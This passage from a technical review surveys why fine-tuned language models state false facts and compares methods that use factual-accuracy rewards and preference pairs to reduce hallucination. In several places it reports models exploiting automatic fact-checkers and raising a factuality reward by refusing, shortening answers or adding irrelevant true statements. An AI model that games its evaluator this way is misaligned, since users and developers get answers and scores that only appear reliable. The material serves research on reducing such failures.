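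A tuned model's report can therefore have a higher share of accurate claims and still contain more errors in total. These figures come from only two models and rely on automatic checkers. Neither study measured citations, so they don't show whether ordinary preference tuning makes a model invent more references.

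## Why do tuned models state things they do not know?

There are two main explanations. One is that fine-tuning examples contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, so it learns to write such details even when it hasn't learned the facts. The other is that the scoring favors a guess over an admission of ignorance. Experiments support both, although most use short questions. The second explanation is more general because it also applies when every training answer comes from the model itself.

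### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first explanation on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They collected 170 answers from the model for each of many short factual questions, and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right and known otherwise. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

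The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the copies had learned few of them. After 50 passes, the copies had memorized every example. A copy trained only on unknown facts then scored 25.8%, down from 37.5% at the earlier stopping point. On the questions that the base model had answered most reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

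Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect in a formula fitted to their results:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%, and learning those too should lower its score to 36.4%. The effect was weaker, but in the same direction, for kinds of question that didn't appear in training. Learning unknown facts about where places are could therefore cause errors about who founded a company.

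Replacing the training answers the model did not know with "I don't know" prevented much of the damage. When half the training facts were unknown, wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to about 22%. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model declined some questions it would have got right.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a reason why the errors spread to other questions. They propose that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example, so it learns a single guess that does tolerably well on all of them:

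$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for prompt $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the single answer distribution that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses it for every unfamiliar prompt. On this account, the model defaults to $P_{\text{unf}}$ whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

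They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were split equally among all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's choices moved toward half B and half C, whatever the right answer was. In a trivia experiment, labeling the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know" taught the model to give that response mainly to unfamiliar questions. When the researchers assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model gave the response equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

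A simpler mechanism may also cause some errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a model may state a new fact where it doesn't belong.

### Why better training text produced a less accurate model

Before the 70B experiment in the previous section, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot study with Llama-2 7B. They trained it to write biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. The same base model wrote some of the training biographies using retrieved passages, which made them more accurate.

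| Version | Training answers | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | None | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The base model's own | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | The model's own, with accurate ones preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
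| DPO | Written with retrieval, preferred to the model's own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last row is surprising because the preferred answers were more accurate than the rejected ones. But those answers drew on retrieved passages that the model trained on them no longer had. Suppose a preferred biography gives the year of a prize, which came from a retrieved page. DPO makes text like this more probable, which can lead the model to write more years and prizes in general. When it later writes about someone else from memory, it produces the same kind of detail and invents much of it. Preferring the more accurate of the model's own answers avoids this, because those answers contain facts it can produce without retrieval.

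The claim counts fit this account. After DPO on the retrieval answers, the model made more claims per biography than the retrieval system it was learning from (47.6 compared with 34.5), but fewer correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the retrieval answers scored only 2.2 points lower than fine-tuning on the model's own answers, a difference that could be chance with 183 biographies. DPO probably did more harm because every pair contrasted retrieval text with the model's own text.

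Lin and colleagues call unfamiliar information the likely cause, but they didn't isolate it. The two sets of DPO pairs may also have differed in style and length. A better test would use retrieval answers stripped of every fact the model didn't know.

Unfamiliar facts also can't explain all the effects of preference tuning. In the 70B experiment, ordinary DPO used only the fine-tuned model's own answers, yet false claims in biographies rose.

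### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring rules encourage guessing. They say pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. Later training could correct this by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know.

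Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

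$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

The arithmetic is sound, but it's less certain that benchmark scoring is why tuned models guess. A benchmark affects a model only indirectly, when developers choose data, methods and versions that raise the score. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of rewards more directly. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO to answer or abstain, giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining guessed more often,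 while the other abstained more often.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the pretraining argument developed from a framework that defines a fact as any statement that could appear in the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it writes something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain. This limitation weakens the connection between the mathematics of pretraining and real-world truth, but it doesn't affect the argument about guessing.

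### Do models respond to penalties?

Telling models that wrong answers will be penalized has had limited success in getting them to abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

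In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. They also abstained more than the models in the earlier test, possibly because the questions were different. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

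Training with a penalty for errors works better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error.

| Penalty during training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

The smaller penalty removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point. The larger one made the model abstain on about a third of the problems. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led another small model to abstain on every puzzle. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

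It's harder to train one model that adjusts to whatever penalty a user states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, and their model responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes other work that ran into the same difficulty. One group attributes it to noisy training, and another to limited model capacity. This difficulty matters for Kalai and colleagues' proposal that a single model could be best at every threshold if the question states the threshold.

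### When an extra claim pays in a long answer

In all these tests, the model either answers a question or declines. In a long report, it similarly has to either state each detail or leave it out. Preference tuning also relies on raters instead of an answer key, and raters often miss errors.

> **Illustration.** *The numbers are invented.* Suppose that each added claim raises a rater's score for an answer by $a$, because fuller answers seem more useful. Each error that the rater detects lowers the score by $b$, and raters detect a share $d$ of all errors. A claim with probability $p$ of being true changes the score by $a-b\,d\,(1-p)$ on average, so adding it pays when
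>
> $$a>b\,d\,(1-p)$$
>
> With $a=1$ and $b=4$, the result depends on how many errors raters detect:
>
> | Errors detected | A claim is worth adding if $p$ is above |
> |---|---|
> | 100% | 0.75 |
> | 75% | 0.67 |
> | 50% | 0.50 |
> | 25% | 0 |

If raters detect every error, a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 0.75. If they detect only 25% of errors, the false claims they miss also earn 1 point, so even a claim with a 10% chance of being true raises the score by 0.1 on average. The raters still dislike errors as much as before, but they miss so many that almost any plausible detail is worth including.

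Tuning may also lower the detection rate. Readers in the study by Wen and colleagues rejected about 53% of a model's wrong answers before it was tuned with the Chatbot Arena reward and 30% afterwards. If those rates applied to single claims, the threshold in the illustration would fall from 0.53 to 0.16.

No study has measured $a$ and $b$ for real raters, so the calculation shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. It also assumes that every error is equally easy to detect. Obscure details are probably harder for raters to check and less likely to be right, which would make the incentive strongest for the claims the model is most likely to get wrong.

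A reward for factual precision sets a different threshold. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if $p$ is above the answer's current precision, as with VeriScore once an answer has $K$ supported claims. Suppose 18 of an answer's 20 claims are supported. Another claim with an 80% chance of support would lower the expected precision from 90% to 89.5%, although in the illustration it would be worth adding even with full detection. The threshold rises as the answer's precision improves, so a precision reward discourages weak guesses but can also make answers shorter. It works as intended only if the checker is reliable, because it favors claims the checker is likely to pass.

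Reward models miss errors too. To test the effects of this, Kang and colleagues trained two reward models based on Llama 2 7B to predict a score of +2 for each correct fact in a text and −3 for each false one. The first learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which contained correct facts that Llama 2 didn't know. Its training data therefore gave high scores to claims it couldn't verify, and it later overrated texts on unfamiliar subjects. The second, which Kang and colleagues call a conservative reward model, learned from Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar subjects mostly came with errors and low scores.

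| Share of facts that are correct | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Tuned with the first reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Tuned with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model tuned with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims than the one tuned with the first reward model, and about as many true ones. It wrote less specific text on unfamiliar subjects. For example, it described *Sam and Friends* as a series of short films with puppets, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog called Sam. The two explanations are linked because the first reward model missed errors about unfamiliar facts and so penalized guessing less.

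### Does tuning damage calibration?

A model can't apply any of these thresholds well unless its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy.

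Researchers disagree about the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes two explanations. One study attributes the problem to instruction tuning and synthetic training data. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) argues that preference tuning concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that might be correct.

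How much tuning harms a model's calibration depends on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models. A reward for correct answers alone left the models the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left them well calibrated. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a wrong guess receives a smaller penalty when the model states lower confidence (0.25 at 50% confidence, compared with 0.81 at 90%).

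Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model that avoids errors must be poorly calibrated. In their proof, calibration compares the probabilities a model gives to texts with how often such texts occur in the training data. A model that says "I don't know" where the training text would state a birthday departs from that data, but it can still be calibrated in the sense that the confidence it reports matches its accuracy.

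A poorly calibrated model can still have some information about what it knows. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models stated in words differed from their accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the gap to about 3 points or less, and the corrected confidence still helped predict when the models would abstain. These results concern whole answers to separate questions. In a long report, a model would have to judge each claim separately and express its doubts in the text, which none of these studies tested.

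## Can preference pairs teach a model to make fewer false claims?

At least in small open models, preference tuning usually lowers the share of claims that are false when the chosen answer in each pair is the more accurate one. The size of the improvement depends on who or what checks the answers, and it is smaller on topics outside the training data. But some tuned models write so much more that they make more false claims in total.

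### FactTune: ranking answers by accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, introduced FactTune, which later methods build on. It needs no human labels and has five steps:

1. A model writes several answers to the same prompt (ten for each biography, six for each medical question).
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims.
3. A scoring method estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.
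4. Every two answers to a prompt form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer. Ten biographies of one person yield 45 pairs, minus any ties.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

Claims can be scored in two ways. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other method uses a model's confidence and needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and a Llama model answers it 20 times. If 14 answers give 1955 and six give 1953, the claim scores 0.7, the share of the most common answer. It gets that score even if the biography said 1953, because the method doesn't compare the answers with the claim. The method therefore favors biographies that cover what the model can answer consistently.

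The peer-reviewed version by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) has larger test sets, with 125 people and 100 medical conditions. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, with FActScore as the checker.

| Version | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false | Share correct | Medical, correct | Medical, false | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
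| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's own tuning) | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |
| FactTune, scored against Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
| FactTune, scored by confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6% |

FactTune more than halved the fine-tuned model's false claims and increased its correct ones when it used Wikipedia as the reference. Confidence scoring helped less and made the biographies shorter. The paper's abstract reports error rates 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's for biographies and 50% lower for medical questions. The table supports the medical figure, but the reduction for biographies calculated from the table is 47%. The preprint reported reductions of 58% and 40% on its smaller test sets.

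The gains were much smaller when Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat itself. Accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions. The gains may have been smaller partly because the training answers came from the older Llama 1. Still, this test is more relevant to a developer whose model has already had ordinary preference tuning.

Training for accuracy may also make the writing somewhat worse in style. In GPT-4's comparisons of fluency, the Wikipedia version beat the fine-tuned model only 33% of the time, while the confidence version beat it 75% of the time. A later round of tuning for general quality could therefore undo some of the improvement in accuracy, although the experiment didn't test this.

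### Masking sentences in Mask-DPO

FactTune scores claims but still trains on whole answers, including the false sentences in chosen answers and the true ones in rejected answers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave both kinds of sentence out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{s\in T_w}\log\rho(s)-\beta\sum_{s\in F_l}\log\rho(s)\Big)\Big]$$

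$T_w$ contains the true sentences in the chosen answer, and $F_l$ contains the false sentences in the rejected one. As in the DPO loss, $\rho$ compares the model in training with the reference model, but here it compares them on one sentence given the text before it.

Suppose the chosen answer about the invented lighthouse says in one sentence that it opened in 1871 (true) and in another that it is 90 metres high (false). The rejected answer gives the same opening year in one sentence and dates the first electric lamp to 1900 (false) in another. Ordinary DPO would make the wrong height more probable. Mask-DPO raises the probability of the opening year in the chosen answer, lowers that of the wrong lamp date in the rejected answer, and uses the other two sentences only as context.

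Gu and colleagues needed a label for every sentence, so they used ANAH-v2, a model trained to mark hallucinated sentences, to label Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to about 8,000 questions. They then tested the tuned model on 177 new questions and 183 biographies.

| Version | New questions, ANAH-v2 | New questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
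| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

ANAH-v2, the model that labeled the training data, also measured the headline gain of 28.3 points. FActScore shows a gain of 6.1 points on the same questions. ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FActScore counts claims, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the annotator. But the improvement from masking also shrinks, from 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 to 2.1 on FActScore, and Mask-DPO beat FactTune by only 1.4 points on biographies.

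Gu and colleagues also varied the source of the training answers. When another model, InternLM2 7B, wrote them, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.4. When Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4, below its level before tuning. Lin and colleagues had seen the same failure with a different model in their pilot study for FLAME.

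### Sentence labels without pairs in FactAlign

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, also train on sentences, but they don't need pairs. They adapt Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labeled good or bad. GPT-3.5 checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence is good only if the passages support all its claims, and training raises the value

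$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(s)-z_0)\big)&\text{if } s \text{ is good}\\[2pt]\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log\rho(s))\big)&\text{if } s \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ is the model's average divergence from the reference, so a good sentence must become more probable than that general drift would make it. A second term does the same for whole answers, which count as good if their $F_1@100$ is above 0.75. Huang and Chen also mixed in general preference data. Without it, the model often repeated itself.

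Gemma 2B's $F_1@100$ rose from 61.7 to 86.5 on LongFact, but its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Most of the gain came from writing more: the average answer grew from 67 claims to 135. The rule for whole answers encourages this, because a short answer can't reach 0.75 however accurate it is. Llama 3 8B, which already wrote long answers, improved more in precision (71.9% to 78.5%), and its average answer grew by only 11 claims.

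Using new answers in each round made a large difference. Huang and Chen ran three rounds, each with answers from the latest version of the model. A single round scored only 77.1, or 73.1 without the sentence-level term.

### Pairs without a fact-checker

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs without a reference text or an outside judge. The method, ACPO, is based on the assumption that a model states what it knows more consistently than what it invents. The model answers each question 30 times, and a small embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence that has a similar meaning to at least one other and loses one point for each sentence that doesn't, so an answer with four repeated sentences and two unique ones scores 2. The highest-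 and lowest-scoring answers then form a pair for DPO.

Building a pair this way took 3.3 seconds, compared with almost 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracted and checked the claims. Chen and colleagues trained ACPO and FactAlign on the same LongFact questions and measured factual precision with FActScore.

| Model and test | Before tuning | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
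| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7 | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9 | 57.1 | 58.0 |

ACPO did better in three of the four comparisons and averaged 1.95 points higher across all four. Its training signal didn't come from a fact-checker, so the model couldn't learn the weaknesses of the fact-checker used to test it.

However, ACPO also rewards a misconception if all 30 answers repeat it. When Chen and colleagues gave Phi-3 a second round of training, its answers became more consistent, but precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

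### F-DPO: correcting the pairs that raters got wrong

All the methods above build new training data from a model's own answers. F-DPO, which Chaduvula and colleagues published in January 2026, instead repairs an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer $h=0$ if it is factual and $h=1$ if it contains a hallucination. For each pair, the difference is

$$\Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

where $h_w$ is the label of the chosen answer and $h_l$ that of the rejected one. If $\Delta h$ is −1, the rater chose a false answer over a factual one, and F-DPO swaps them. This is called label flipping. The method then subtracts a penalty from the DPO margin $m$:

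$$m=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

After flipping, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual, and 0 if both answers have the same label. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

In the earlier question about Australia's capital, the rater chose the sentence naming Sydney ($h_w=1$) over "Canberra" ($h_l=0$), so $\Delta h$ is −1. Flipping the pair makes "Canberra" the chosen answer and changes $\Delta h$ to 1. Before training, $m$ is 0 and the ordinary loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 100, the value inside $\sigma$ is −10 and the loss is 10.

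What matters for training is the gradient, which shows how strongly the pair pushes the margin upward. It is proportional to

$$w=\sigma\big(\beta(\lambda\,\Delta h-m)\big)$$

| Margin $m$ in favor of "Canberra" | $w$ with flipping only ($\lambda=0$) | $w$ with $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

A penalty of 100 therefore only doubles the strength of the push at the start. The larger effect comes later, because ordinary DPO pushes less once the model has learned a pair, while F-DPO keeps pushing at almost full strength until the margin approaches 100. At a margin of 20, the odds of "Canberra" over the Sydney sentence are already nearly 500 million times those in the reference model.

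The weight on pairs with $\Delta h=0$ still shrinks as usual, so the factual pairs account for a growing share of each update and may crowd out other preferences. Raising $\lambda$ also has little effect once $w$ is close to 1. With $\lambda=50$, $w$ is already 0.99 at the start of training, which fits the finding that $\lambda$ values from 50 to 100 worked about equally well. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend 100 and warn that higher values may suppress helpfulness and style.

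Without flipping, the misordered pair would keep $\Delta h=-1$ and $w$ would start at 0.00005, so training would practically ignore the pair. The penalty alone therefore removes most of the harm the misordered pair would do, while flipping turns it into a useful example. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with flipping alone, 3.2% with the penalty alone and 0.8% with both.

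### Results on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues trained models on 45,000 pairs. For some of these pairs, a language model wrote false answers by adding two or three errors to correct ones. They tested the models on held-out questions from the same dataset and on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

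| Model | Held-out, before tuning | Held-out, DPO | Held-out, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before tuning | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
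| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the held-out questions, F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven models, including the five whose rate DPO had raised. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% untuned to 11.6% with F-DPO, so the paper's claim that F-DPO consistently improves on the untuned models is not quite right. All the held-out rates are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 questions. If so, Gemma-2-2B's increase is nine answers and could be chance.

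Binary labels suit short answers better than reports. Under the labeling prompt, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any error, is vague, or leaves out a fact. A report with one false claim out of sixty therefore gets the same label as a report with thirty false claims. If both reports in a pair have at least one fault, $\Delta h$ is 0 and F-DPO treats the pair just as DPO would.

### Does a different judge agree?

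GPT-4o-mini both labeled F-DPO's training data and judged the results. If it mislabels some kinds of true or false statements, the tuned models may learn its mistakes, and it may then score those mistakes as correct. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ratings on a sample of answers, which supports the scores in general but doesn't rule out errors shared by the training labels and the evaluation.

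The scores also reflect more than factual accuracy. In one example, a user asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The DPO model complied and scored 1. The F-DPO model declined most of the request and scored 9, partly for legal and ethical reasons. Some of the fall in "hallucinations" may therefore come from refusals. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers rated unhelpful or incomplete also fell from 49% to 12%, so its large improvement may not be mainly in factual accuracy.

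The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has fixed answers, so its scores don't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 50.0% of the time before tuning, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is good evidence of a real change, though not of a change in long texts.

FactTune has the best evidence from human evaluation. Tian and colleagues hired people to count the facts and errors in 25 texts from each version of a Llama 1 model, and gave them the relevant Wikipedia article for reference.

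| Checker and task | Supervised fine-tuning only | FactTune |
|---|---|---|
| People, biographies | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| FActScore, biographies | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| People, medical questions | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| FActScore, medical questions | 53.4% | 80.6% |

Human evaluation showed as large an improvement as FActScore on biographies, and about two thirds as large on medical questions. The samples are small, but a gain of 18 to 26 points is unlikely to come only from the model exploiting the checker.

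Combining several metrics may make a checker harder to exploit. In *OLAPH*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs for medical questions by scoring answers on wording, similarity in meaning, and lists of statements that a good answer should contain. They report that factual accuracy also improved on metrics they hadn't used in training. However, their hallucination measure counts only contradictions of the listed statements, so it misses invented details about anything else.

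### Do the gains carry over to new topics?

Accuracy gains from preference training carry over in part to other topics. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on biographies, its accuracy on medical questions rose by 1.6 points, compared with 4.8 when they trained it on medical questions. Training on medical questions raised its accuracy on biographies by 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 from training on biographies.

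Huang and Chen trained Gemma 2B on factuality data from 19 of LongFact's 38 topics. On the other 19, general preference data alone raised its $F_1@100$ from 61.4 to 68.2, and adding the factuality data raised it to 72.2, a further gain of 4.0 points. On the topics it covered, the factuality data added 7.0 points. Gu and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of pairs, adding topics helped more than adding questions on the same topics.

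F-DPO's large gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval, where few answers scored below 5 to begin with. The share of such answers fell in four models and rose in three, although two of those rises amount to about one answer each. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out questions, got worse.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims?

The table gives the average number of claims per answer before and after tuning, to show whether a model corrected its errors or just made fewer claims. The figures for FactAlign and ACPO are estimates calculated from average precision and the average number of claims.

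| Method, model and test | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune (Wikipedia), Llama 2 7B, biographies | 13.5 → 19.3 | 6.5 → 2.8 |
| FactTune (Wikipedia), Llama-2-Chat 7B, biographies | 21.4 → 20.0 | 6.3 → 4.4 |
| FactTune (confidence), Llama 2 7B, biographies | 13.5 → 11.7 | 6.5 → 3.5 |
| Mask-DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |
| FactAlign, Gemma 2B, LongFact | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 |
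| FactAlign, Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 87 → 104 | 34 → 29 |
| ACPO, Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |
| ACPO, Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |

False claims fell in six of the eight cases. Mask-DPO halved them but also removed more than a quarter of the correct claims. ACPO had a better trade-off on Phi-3's biographies, where it removed about 20 false claims and only two correct ones. FactAlign made Gemma 2B more precise but nearly doubled its false claims, because the answers became twice as long.

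Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvements. When Chen and colleagues labeled the shortest answer as the preferred one, Phi-3's biographies shrank to about 11 claims, but precision was 42.8%, hardly different from before tuning. The pairs have to distinguish claims the model is likely to get right from those it isn't. How much the model says depends on the score used to label the pairs. Huang and Chen trained versions of FactAlign on different mixtures of precision-based and recall-based labels. Depending on the mixture, the tuned models' answers ranged from short and accurate to long with more errors.

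## What happens when factual accuracy becomes the reward?

When developers reward a model for factual accuracy, a larger share of its claims are true, but the model may also learn to raise its score by saying less, refusing to answer, or adding true statements that have little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance or coverage as well reduces these problems but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Most of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

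The experiments below train online, mostly with GRPO, so a checker has to score the model's answers during training.

### Reasoning models were less precise

Reasoning models, which developers train mainly on mathematics and programming, write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, compared two reasoning models with related models that answer directly. The researchers ran VeriScore on answers to six sets of prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which model in each pair followed the instructions better.

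| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise on all six sets. GPT-4o still preferred their answers on average, so a developer who relied on such a judge would have concluded that the models had improved.

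The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models in each pair may differ in other parts of their training. The models also date from early 2025, so the gap may be different for current reasoning models.

### A reward with three terms

The same researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about facts before answering. They scored only the final answer, with this reward:

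$$R(y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,\big]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims in answer $y$ and $T$ is the total number of claims.

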